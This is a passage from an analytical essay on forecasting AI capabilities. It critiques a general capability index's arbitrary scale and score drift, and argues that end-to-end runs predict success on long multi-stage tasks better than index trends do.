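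Four models are therefore too few to show whether the index predicts Vending-Bench 2 balances in general, but they do show that it can be badly wrong about a particular model. Fable 5.2 scored five points higher than Astra on the index and had twice its success rate on freelance projects, yet made 38% less money from the vending machine. Fable 5.2 bargained poorly with suppliers, a weakness that would hardly matter to a freelancer who receives a complete brief.

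A larger test should compare models released at about the same time. Otherwise their release dates might predict the balances as well as the index does.

### Points of no fixed size

Lewis's objection to treating METR's hours as units of ability also applies to index points. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. That choice is harmless, like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the relative size of the steps between scores comes from the curve Epoch AI assumes, which is a more serious problem.

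Replacing every capability and difficulty *x* with e^(*x*/10), and changing the formula to match, would leave the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. The steps from 150 to 160 and from 160 to 170 are equal on the old scale, but on the new one the second is 2.7 times as large as the first. No benchmark result could show which scale is right, so a straight line on a graph of the index doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily, and an upward bend doesn't prove that it is accelerating.

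Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results. Between September and late October, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166. Comparing a September score with an October one could therefore introduce a spurious difference of two or three points, about half of Fable 5.2's lead. Comparing scores from the same date is safer, since the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 changed by only one point.

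The best reply is that a forecaster only needs to know how campaign results change as the index rises. Those results have their own units, such as dollars earned or projects accepted, so the forecaster doesn't need a unit of ability. A forecaster who used the stretched scale would also fit a different curve between the index and the results. The new curve would cancel out the stretching, so the forecast for a model with an index score of 160 would be the same on either scale.

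This reply is convincing for models within the range already tested. Beyond that range, the forecaster has to assume that the trend on some scale stays linear, and two scales that match for every past model can diverge on the next one. A good record of predictions on one scale would be a reason to keep using it. But Fable 5.2 scored above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra, so that trend has recently been a poor guide to the frontier.

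### From a trend in scores to a campaign

The highest index score rose by about 24 points between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and Fable 5.2's in November 2026, or 1.6 points a month. If that rate continues, the top score will reach about 193 in November 2027. If each point also keeps raising the odds of success on a freelance project by 15%, the best automation rate will be about 92% by then. Across the range of plausible values for GPT-5, the forecast runs from 81% to 97%.

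Suppose that a campaign consists of ten stages, each as hard as an average freelance project, and that all ten must succeed. If the stages are independent, the forecast for the campaign is 43%, with a range from 12% to 74%. That range is 62 percentage points wide, compared with 16 for a single project. It would be wider still if it included uncertainty about whether the index will keep rising at the same rate, whether the agent can retry failed stages, and whether working through all ten makes each one harder.

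The forecaster also needs to know how difficult the campaign is, which component scores alone can't show. Mantell and Stewart describe SpireClimb, a benchmark in which models play the strategy game *Slay the Spire* for long stretches without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. The model and the rules of the game were largely the same, and the model's single index score can't account for both results. Someone had to test the model at the hardest level to find out how much more difficult it was.

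A few end-to-end runs with current models are more useful to a forecaster than a more precise index of general capability. They show roughly where the campaign lies on the difficulty scale, and the trend in general scores can then suggest how soon a whole generation of models will reach that level. The trend is much less useful for predicting which leading model will reach it first.
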